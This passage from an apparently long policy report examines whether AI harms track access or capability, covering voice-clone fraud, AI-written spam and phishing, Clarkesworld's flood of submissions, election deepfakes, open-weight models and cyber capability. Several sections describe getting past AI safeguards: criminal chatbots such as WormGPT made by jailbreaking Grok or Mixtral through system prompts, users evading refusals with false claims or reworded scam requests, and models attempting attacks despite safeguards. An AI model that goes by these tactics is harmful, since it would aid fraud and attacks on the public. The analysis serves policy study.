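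Tick-box consent has survived since then, at least in part. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED how they verify consent. ElevenLabs replied that it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and that software and staff look for violations, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). Later that year the Consumer Federation of America complained that Speechify had virtually no safeguards. *Alania-2* (2026), a November paper by the developers of a Turkish system, acknowledges the same gap in their product. The system's fine-tuned clones require a live reading that matches the speaker, but its instant clones rely only on the user's word.

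A working block on famous voices would have stopped the clips of January 2023 and the Biden call. It would not protect a private person whose son has posted a video online because, as with sexual images, a list of public figures leaves out the people whose voices a scammer would clone to call their relatives. According to Fora Soft (2026), ElevenLabs charged $6 a month for instant cloning in November 2026, a trivial expense for anyone who expects to steal thousands.

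### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced Voice Engine on 29 March 2024, about sixteen months after building it. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) said that the model could reproduce a voice from 15 seconds of audio and that the company would not release it widely for now because it could be misused. A small group of partners had tested the model, including a health system that restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and could not let their own users create voices.

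OpenAI released Voice Engine's speech without its ability to clone voices. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model ran ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and a service for developers from November, both limited to voices that OpenAI had made with professional actors. Millions of people could therefore listen to Voice Engine, but almost nobody had access to its harmful ability, which was to imitate a voice of the user's choice.

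The restriction has loosened only slightly. In December 2025 OpenAI announced broader access to "Custom Voices", but *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) limited it to eligible customers. OpenAI's current developer instructions still reserve cloning from a recording for customers who apply through its sales team. These customers must also upload a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent, in a voice that matches the sample, and each organisation can make at most 20 such voices. Any developer can create a new voice from a written description, though OpenAI tells them not to ask for an imitation of a named person.

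The contrast between Voice Engine and ElevenLabs' first product supports the access explanation if the two were about equally good. OpenAI had the ability for months before the 4chan clips, and the public abuse began when another company gave a similar ability to everyone. The support is limited because no outsiders compared the two systems in early 2023, and OpenAI's few partners were under contract and unlikely to cause a scandal.

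There is also no sign that OpenAI's restraint made cloned voices scarce. Fortune (2024) pointed out at the time that several start-ups already sold voice cloning, and the Biden call had gone out two months before OpenAI's announcement. One company's refusal limits a harm only while others lack the ability or also refuse. OpenAI may still have gained something by using the delay to warn governments and urge banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

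### What victims report losing

Telephone fraud leaves little public trace, unlike celebrity clips, which people post. The best American figures come from victims' complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the first in the series with a section on AI. It counts 22,364 AI-related complaints, about 2% of the roughly one million the centre received. Victims reported losing $893 million in these cases, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses from all internet crime.

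| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | $8,648.6 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3,046.6 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $19.5 million | $2,134.7 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19.0 million | $929.3 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $12.6 million | $362.9 million | 3.5% |
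| All internet crime | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. It often involves fake videos of famous people and chatbots that keep up thousands of conversations, so most of the losses cannot be attributed to cloned voices. The crime most closely tied to cloning is the "distress scam", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to it, which is 0.6% of the AI-related losses and 0.02% of the total. Criminals also clone executives' voices to order payments, but the $30 million for business email compromise (fraud in which someone impersonates a manager or supplier) covers AI-written emails too.

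These figures are probably too low. The centre applies the AI label when a complaint refers to AI, and someone completely fooled by a clone has no reason to mention it. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment fraud do not realise AI played a part. Other victims never complain to the FBI. The size of the undercount is unknown, but even if the true losses from distress scams were twenty times the recorded $5 million, they would be $100 million, still less than 0.5% of the recorded total.

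The same label can also cover too many cases. A complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" would qualify even if the swindlers had used no AI. Distress scams predate voice cloning, and a frightened parent may sincerely report hearing a son's voice when the caller was a stranger sobbing. In 2024 police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, investigated dozens of calls in which criminals had allegedly used AI to sound like relatives or police officers, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation*. Without recordings, it is difficult to establish which calls involved a clone.

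The FBI's breakdown also lists no crime type for 8,868 of the AI-related complaints, or 40%, which account for $95 million. Each complaint should have exactly one type, but the listed types add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million. The FBI does not explain the gap. Some of the complaints without a type could be distress scams.

No earlier figures exist to compare with these. The FBI's tables comparing 2023, 2024 and 2025 have no row for AI, and Axios reported in 2025 that the Federal Trade Commission, which also collects fraud reports, had no specific data on voice cloning. Broader categories show little sign of a turning point in early 2023. Losses to business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Losses to confidence and romance fraud, which includes calls from supposed grandchildren, barely changed between 2023 and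 2024, then rose by 38% in 2025. But losses to internet crime as a whole rose by 26% that year, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Cloned voices are at most a small part of either business email compromise or confidence and romance fraud.

Abuse of voice cloning within days of easy access is well documented, but nobody yet knows whether a wave of voice fraud has begun, or when. The FBI's figures for 2026 will allow the first comparison between years. A rise may partly reflect more victims suspecting a clone and mentioning AI in their complaints, rather than more fraud.

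## ChatGPT's launch

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 is a good test of whether AI harms follow wider access, because people outside OpenAI had already been using closely related models for more than two years. Unlike most scam calls, emails, job advertisements and letters of complaint leave dated records, so researchers can track AI writing month by month before and after the launch.

### From a waiting list to a free web page

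In June 2020 OpenAI opened a programming interface to GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text it receives. Developers had to apply and wait for approval. In November 2021 the company dropped the waiting list, and people in supported countries could sign up and pay by the token. They could also use the model without writing code, by typing into a page on OpenAI's website.

GPT-3 was awkward to use, though. If a user told it to explain the moon landing to a child, it might continue with a list of similar instructions. In January 2022 OpenAI changed the default to models it had trained further on answers written by people and on people's rankings of the models' own answers. OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a later model in this line, GPT-3.5, for conversation.

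Language models could already write a plausible letter or short story before ChatGPT launched. The launch changed price, sign-up and ease of use. ChatGPT was free, and anyone with an account could ask for something in ordinary words and then ask for changes. Price probably mattered least, because a 3,000-word story cost only about 8 cents at the 2 cents per thousand tokens that OpenAI charged for its largest GPT-3 model in autumn 2022. OpenAI also narrowed access in one respect by training ChatGPT to decline some requests.

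A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its launch, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) points out that Google, Meta and smaller firms soon released their own chatbots. The audience for AI writing tools is therefore larger than ChatGPT's user count. Growth on this scale matters most for harms that arise in ordinary use, such as false court citations and bad answers to users in crisis.

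### Is following instructions an ability?

If following plain instructions counts as a new capability, then both capability and access jumped in 2022, and either could explain a harm that began in early 2023. Which one explains it depends on whether an expert could already have got the same results from GPT-3.

OpenAI's researchers asked people to compare answers from GPT-3 with answers from an instruction-trained model of the same size, and the raters preferred the newer model 85% of the time. When the researchers first gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, as a practised user might, that preference fell to 71%. Skilled prompting closed only part of the gap, so even experts gained some capability from the newer model. However, the raters were judging general helpfulness, and writing a junk email or a bad short story requires much less capability.

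The instruction-trained models had been on sale to the public for ten months when ChatGPT launched. If their ability alone had been enough to make AI text spread, the spread should have started during 2022.

### Complaints, press releases and job advertisements

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, looked for that spread in four large collections of documents from January 2022 onwards. They did not try to judge single documents, which is error-prone. Their method treats each month's text as a mixture:

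observed text = (1 − *α*) × human text + *α* × AI text

The researchers estimated the typical word frequencies of human and AI writing from samples of each, then found the share *α* that best fitted the month's text as a whole.

| Collection | Estimate before launch (false positives) | Start of the rise | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a US financial regulator | 1.5% | 3–4 months after launch | 15.3% in August 2023, 17.7% in August 2024 |
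| Press releases on Newswire | 2–3% | 3–4 months after launch | 24.3% in December 2023, 23.8% in September 2024 |
| Job advertisements from small companies | 0–2% | 5 months after launch | 6–10% in July 2023 |
| United Nations press releases | About 2.5% | During 2023 | 10.1% in the third quarter of 2023, 13.7% a year later |

To check their method, Liang and colleagues mixed known amounts of AI text into documents from before the launch. The method overestimated the share of AI text by up to 3.3 percentage points. This error is small compared with most of these rises, but it means the UN's 3.1% for early 2023 is hardly distinguishable from zero.

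The flat stretch during 2022 supports the access explanation. The delay after the launch means that new capabilities could also explain the change, because OpenAI released GPT-4, a much better model, on 14 March 2023, about when the first curves bend. But only ChatGPT subscribers paying $20 a month got GPT-4, while free users kept the older model. A few months' delay is also to be expected while people hear about a tool and try it at work.

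From late 2023 the estimates barely rose, although ChatGPT's audience kept growing, perhaps because people who wanted help with such documents were already using it. The method may also miss text from newer models, and it cannot reliably detect heavily edited AI text, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their figures as a lower bound.

These figures don't measure harm. A person who uses a chatbot to complain about a bank may just write a better complaint. By late 2024, the AI share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tools may help people with less education to be heard.

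### Spam and fraudulent email

In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University and the University of Chicago did something similar for criminals, using unsolicited and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email, so the researchers assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's launch and counted any of those emails that a detector flagged as a false alarm. They calibrated three detectors this way and also tested them on emails they had generated with AI.

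The most precise detector attributed at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise to AI in April 2025. Greenberg, in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated*, reports that AI-generated spam began to rise in November 2022 and increased continually until early 2024. This gradual rise from the month ChatGPT launched fits the access explanation well, because GPT-3 could already write passable spam. The percentages cover text from any model, including downloadable ones that criminals also use, so they do not measure misuse of ChatGPT alone.

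We also can't tell from a share whether AI emails replaced human ones or added to them. Suppose people used to send 100 spam emails a day. If AI only replaces some of those, a 51% share means 51 AI emails and 49 human ones, with no increase in spam. If people still send all 100, a 51% share means 104 extra emails, so spam has roughly doubled. For business email compromise, a 14% share means at most about 16 extra emails for every 100 sent before.

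The content of the emails gives some evidence of whether AI spam is replacing human-written spam or adding to it. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes AI emails as more formal and grammatical than human ones, but no more urgent. Many spam messages were reworded versions of one another. The polish suggests that the same senders are writing the same emails in better English, which would be replacement. Rewording helps a sender get more copies past the filters, which could be addition. For business email compromise, replacement seems more likely, since the losses reported to the FBI barely rose between 2023 and 2025.

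If AI mainly rewrites emails that the same criminals would have sent anyway, the FBI's figures for 2026 should again show losses to business email compromise growing no faster than losses to internet crime as a whole, even if the AI-written share has passed 14%. In 2025, losses to business email compromise grew by 10%, while losses to all internet crime grew by 26%. Much faster growth in email compromise losses would be evidence that AI is doing more than rewriting those emails, though a few very large thefts could also cause it. Barracuda could run a more direct test by counting human-written scam emails per mailbox, which should have fallen if AI-written ones replaced them.

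More AI text does not necessarily mean more victims, either. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people. Emails that a model tailored to each recipient using web searches got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. It made no difference whether a person or a model wrote the generic email, so a criminal who only uses a chatbot to write the usual message may gain little from each one.

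Criminals rarely seem to personalise phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used language models to classify 6,000 emails from an archive of real phishing. It found that 8.6% of the real attack emails were personalised, compared with 75–92% of those that the researchers' own AI systems wrote from social media posts. Some of the archive predates ChatGPT, so the current share could be higher. Still, the gap suggests that many criminals have not started using AI to personalise their emails, which is the most damaging use of a tool they can easily get.

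The models have also improved since the launch. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails from a GPT model, compared with 69–79% for emails that followed an expert method. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), 54% clicked on fully automated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. Each experiment had only about 100 participants, too few to show that AI and experts are equally effective. But if personalised fraud surges in the next few years, better models will be a plausible cause alongside wider access.

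### The magazine that closed its doors

The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld accepts stories from anyone and pays by the word. Before ChatGPT, its editor, Neil Clarke, occasionally banned people for submitting plagiarised work. Marginal Revolution's *One path for science fiction submissions?* (2023) reproduces his graph of the bans. A reader estimated from the graph that there were under 20 a month until October 2022, about 50 in December, 115 in January and nearly 350 in part of February. On 20 February, more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and Clarke stopped accepting stories.

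This curve turns upward within weeks of the launch and well before GPT-4. Clarke has not published the method for identifying AI stories or its error rate. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) also mentions a separate spike in plagiarism in late 2022, which may account for some of December's cases but can hardly explain February's.

Here the AI text appears to have added to human work rather than replaced it. Clarke wrote that 38% of February's submissions had ended in bans. If that figure and the count of 350 cover the same days, about 570 other stories arrived in roughly half a month. That is close to the magazine's later pace of about 1,100 a month, excluding banned submissions.

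Most of the senders came from outside science fiction. Clarke blamed "side hustle" promoters who advertised easy money with ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023). Magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions suffered most. Even stories too poor to sell did harm, because each one took up an editor's time. GPT-3 could have produced such stories in 2020, so this is one of the strongest cases for wider access as the cause, though the promoters' publicity was probably a second cause.

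Clarkesworld reopened in March 2023 with an automated check that moves suspicious stories into a separate queue, which Clarke reads himself. The magazine has since stayed open through surges that Clarke calls significantly worse than the first. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) reports an average of 1,233 submissions a month after bans, about 130 more than in 2024. Suspicious stories account for the whole increase, since they also rose by about 130 a month. Misuse grew, but a defence late in the causal chain kept it from closing the magazine again, though this defence takes many hours of Clarke's time.

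### The election fakes that did not swamp 2024

Many people expected something similar to happen to the 2024 elections, with far more serious results. Simon and Altay quote a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon". By 2024, almost anyone could generate false text, pictures and voices.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that content similar to the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

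The News Literacy Project, which tracked falsehoods about the US election, found "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited videos, seven times as often as AI content. At that ratio, doubling the AI content would have increased the combined total by only an eighth.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted a small effect, and a database of known cases will miss fakes that nobody noticed, especially text. But a separate list that the German Marshall Fund started in September 2023 had only 133 entries. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that two of the biggest falsehoods of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

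Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the result to demand. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and they had plenty before AI. A new fake competes with those claims for attention, and being cheap to make does not get it an audience. Even a fake that reaches voters may not change their votes. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. Those experiments tested ordinary persuasion, however, not fabricated recordings.

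Fear of punishment is another possible limit. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants tried to reduce legal and reputational risks by making their use of AI obvious or using it to promote their own side. The consultant behind the fake Biden call in New Hampshire faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that nobody repeated the stunt. The people who sent stories to Clarkesworld risked only a ban and didn't need an audience.

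The formula for harmful successes multiplies access by the number of people willing to act and the chance that an attempt works. In 2024, the last two factors seem to have been low for deceptive election fakes, so easier access probably added few harmful successes.

### The midterms of 2026

Two years later, American campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements by May 2026, 164 by early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), and 220 by October. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting such advertisements, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of them (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Spending in the 2024 cycle was about $50,000.

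Some of the advertisements showed events that never happened. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes one showing Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards reading "Death to America". Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI videos carried no disclosure.

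The $187 million is what campaigns paid to show the advertisements, not a measure of deception. Without AI, they might have spent much of it on conventional advertisements, and the total includes advertisements that AI merely enhanced. But the Wesleyan Media Project finds its cases through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing, and it acknowledges in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that it misses less obvious uses.

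The rise shows that demand can change. Campaigns can pay to reach an audience, so distribution is less of an obstacle for them, and they may have become less worried about their reputations. Better technology could also explain the rise. OpenAI opened Sora to customers only a month after the 2024 presidential election, so the scarcity of realistic fake video that year is weak evidence about demand for it.

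Refusals by popular chatbots do not seem to have been much of a barrier in 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center, but their safeguards against fake images still had significant flaws. Ten days before the vote, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported that the ads' effect on the election and society was yet to be seen. The earlier field experiments give some reason to expect the effect on votes to be small.

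## Open-weight language models

People have used open image models to make fake sexual images and child abuse material, which hotlines and researchers can count. Language models with public weights date back further, to at least 2019, but investigators have traced much less harm to them. Three releases prompted warnings specific enough to check: OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and the strong Chinese models of 2025 and 2026.

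### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write realistic paragraphs, and Synced (2019) reported that OpenAI withheld the code and training data because of fears of machine-written fake news. OpenAI published the weights for four sizes of the model, from smallest to largest. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, one with 774 million in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the plan, explains that the intervals allowed time to analyse risks. According to VentureBeat, the company also wanted to use findings from the smaller models to make decisions about the larger ones.

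Nine months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. In a survey by Cornell University, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to publish the largest model.

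The nine months covered only the smaller models, because OpenAI published the largest one together with its findings. Misuse could also have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone. Still, Liang and colleagues' estimates of AI text in complaints and press releases were close to zero in 2022, so GPT-2's output had not become common in at least those kinds of writing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once such models wrote more reliably and coherently. If so, wide access to GPT-2 did little harm because the model was not capable enough.

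### The LLaMA leak

Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers in February 2023. Within days someone had put the full model on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. Access widened while the model stayed the same, so the leak is an unusually clear case for studying the effect of access alone.

In a June 2023 letter to Meta, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned that people could use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They said that LLaMA, when asked, wrote a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and needs money, while ChatGPT refused.

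The letter lists little actual misuse of LLaMA. People had used it to create profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford researchers had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, because it gave false and troubling answers. The letter describes worse abuse of other systems: malware, phishing and financial fraud with the hosted ChatGPT, and pornographic fakes of real people with Stable Diffusion. The senators were making a case against Meta, so they had every reason to include serious examples. Still, three months is a short time for misuse to come to light, and scam victims cannot tell which model wrote the message.

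Spam data also suggest that the leak mattered little. AI-written spam began to rise around the time of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, about three months before the leak.

### When an open model is worth the trouble

The senators' example also shows why refusals do little to stop written scams. If ChatGPT refuses, the user can ask again without mentioning the pretence, requesting only a worried message to a parent about a stolen wallet. Honest travellers need such messages too, so a provider cannot refuse them all. A request to undress the woman in a photograph is much easier to recognise as abuse.

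A user has a reason to switch to an open model if it gives a better chance of success than a hosted one. In simplified form, that means

*s*ₒ > *s*ₕ × (1 − *ρ*)

where *s*ₒ and *s*ₕ are the chances that the open and the hosted model do the job when they answer, and *ρ* is the share of requests that the hosted model still refuses after the user has reworded them. Suppose the hosted model succeeds 90% of the time and the open one 60%. If the hosted model refuses 5% of requests for scam emails, it still succeeds 85.5% of the time and is the better choice. If it refuses 95% of requests for sexual images, its success rate falls to 4.5%, and the open model wins easily. With these invented success rates, switching pays once the hosted model refuses more than a third of requests. The cost and difficulty of running an open model raise that threshold, while fear of being identified lowers it.

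Image generators and language models also differ in the hardware they need. Many image generators run on an ordinary phone or laptop, but the best open language models are far too large for that. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters (Sivesind, *Alert*, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 372 gigabytes, more than 15 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Researchers from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) that this hardware requirement limits misuse of the largest open models mainly to well-resourced actors.

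That barrier is lower than it looks. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best AI within a year (*Open-weight models*). People can also rent the large models. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated that, at the developers' prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with the hosted Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A company that rents out an open model can still monitor its customers, but the model's developer cannot make it do so.

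### What criminals use

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have offered chatbots that supposedly answer anything. The best known, WormGPT, ran on GPT-J, an open model older than LLaMA, and cost €60 to €100 a month, according to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025). One of its creators soon shut it down, but other sellers reused the name. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* describes two later versions. One, advertised in October 2024, used Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The other, from February 2025, used the hosted version of Grok. The sellers controlled both through system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a user's message. Sellers therefore need neither a new model nor open weights to offer a criminal chatbot.

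Some of these services mostly cheat their own customers. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked code of one. It had more than 4,000 registered users, of whom about 200 had paid. The service used an ordinary open Mistral model, which was instructed to pose as an AI without limits. It paraphrased public articles on cybersecurity and had none of the advertised network scanning or self-modifying viruses. Such subscriptions cost between $60 and $700, so the service would have earned only about $140,000 even if every paying user had paid the top price once.

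Criminals can also get uncensored models without going through a seller. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found versions of open models that other people had altered to produce malicious code and other harmful content. Forum users shared scripts for building cheap substitutes for the paid chatbots. These findings show that uncensored models are easy to find, but they don't show how much crime the models add.

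Most criminals seem to prefer mainstream AI products. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that criminals had mostly adopted these products, and that beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. In July 2026, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require much more expertise and computing power (Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*). This is one expert's impression rather than a count, but it agrees with the forum study.

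The evidence on how well refusals work is mixed. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) draws on records of prompts from the computers of people who used hosted AI tools for crime. Most got past refusals with simple claims, such as claiming to own the system they were targeting. One gave up on a restricted model and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. But the records leave out people who run models only on their own machines, including any who had already left hosted tools because of refusals.

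Antipov (2026) reports in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* that the security company ReliaQuest reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that hosted models' safeguards interrupt attacks midway and that criminals cannot reliably get round them. Some therefore move to open models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral, accepting lower quality because no provider can cut them off. Hughes and colleagues also found signs that safeguards have an effect. The two security companies could both be right if refusals rarely stop ordinary programming but do interrupt obvious attacks. Neither has published the figures needed to check this, such as how often each kind of request fails.

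Providers' reports cannot show which kind of model matters more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind one operation may use different models at different stages, and each provider sees only its own part.

### Chinese models and the gap

In August 2026, Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 prompted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to warn publicly about open models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Like those who had warned about GPT-2 and LLaMA, Brockman assumed that the open model would be good enough to matter. That was doubtful for the first famous Chinese release, DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they also say that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's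 Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

The usual way to measure the gap is to find the date when the best hosted models were as good as today's best open one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, does this with a method from school testing. It estimates an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, so that the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

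*p*ᵢⱼ = *σ*(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. CAISI then compares the abilities of models with their release dates. AISI compares success rates on sets of cyber tasks, while Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index.

| What the test measured | Open model | Tester and date | Months behind |
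|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | Best open models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 |
| Overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 |
| Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Best open models | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 |

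The six-month gap for GLM-5.2 is the time between its release and that of GPT-5.2, the hosted model that CAISI judged similar overall. AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and different models, so their figures don't establish that the gap narrowed and then widened again.

Results depend heavily on the choice of test. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro seemed only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics (97% against 100% on one test) but solved only an estimated 32% of difficult cyber tasks, compared with GPT-5.5's 71%.

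Kimi K3 showed a similar contrast in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten leading American models in tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. But a joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment found that K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the best hosted models did so in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best hosted models.

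K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Some criminals could therefore use it, even if better tools exist. It is too early to say how much harm these models have done. The strongest had been public for less than six months by December 2026, and hosted models improved at about the same time. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two hosted models in April 2026. The increase in attacks that *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes could therefore be due more to better hosted models than to open weights.

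### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the danger of an open model depends on what people could do without it. Their analysis has six steps: identify the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the ease of defending against that added risk, and the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Some, for instance, had shown that a model could give dangerous information but had not checked whether the same information was already online.

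This approach helps explain the weaker record for text. A fraudster who already had ChatGPT gained little from LLaMA, but someone refused by a hosted image generator could gain a great deal from Stable Diffusion. By the same reasoning, one would expect open language models to cause more harm in tasks that hosted models reliably refuse.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and wrote that the risk would evolve with models and defences. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. This was a research demonstration of a related task, not a crime, but it means that the low 2024 estimate needs a new analysis.

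Small increases in risk can also compound. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution modest, but after ten releases the attack would succeed about 2.6 times as often. Comparing each release only with the previous one would miss the cumulative increase.

A developer cannot correct a wrong estimate by taking an open model back, so Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious limits before an open release. Openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a 2026 breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation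 SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can respond.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, much less than the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full. Anything Z.ai has learned about misuse since publishing the weights can affect only its next release.

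## Cyberattack and biology

Image editing on X and story-writing chatbots did most of their damage after many people could use them. Cyberattack and biology are the most likely exceptions to this pattern. One capable group can break into many companies, and one successful release of a dangerous microbe could kill a great many people. In both fields, a better model might therefore cause serious harm even when only a few people can use it.

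### Cyber capability moves first

In 2026 developers kept their strongest hacking models from the public, at least at first, so capability and access changed on different dates. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, describes a model called Claude Mythos Preview that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and using them in attacks. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

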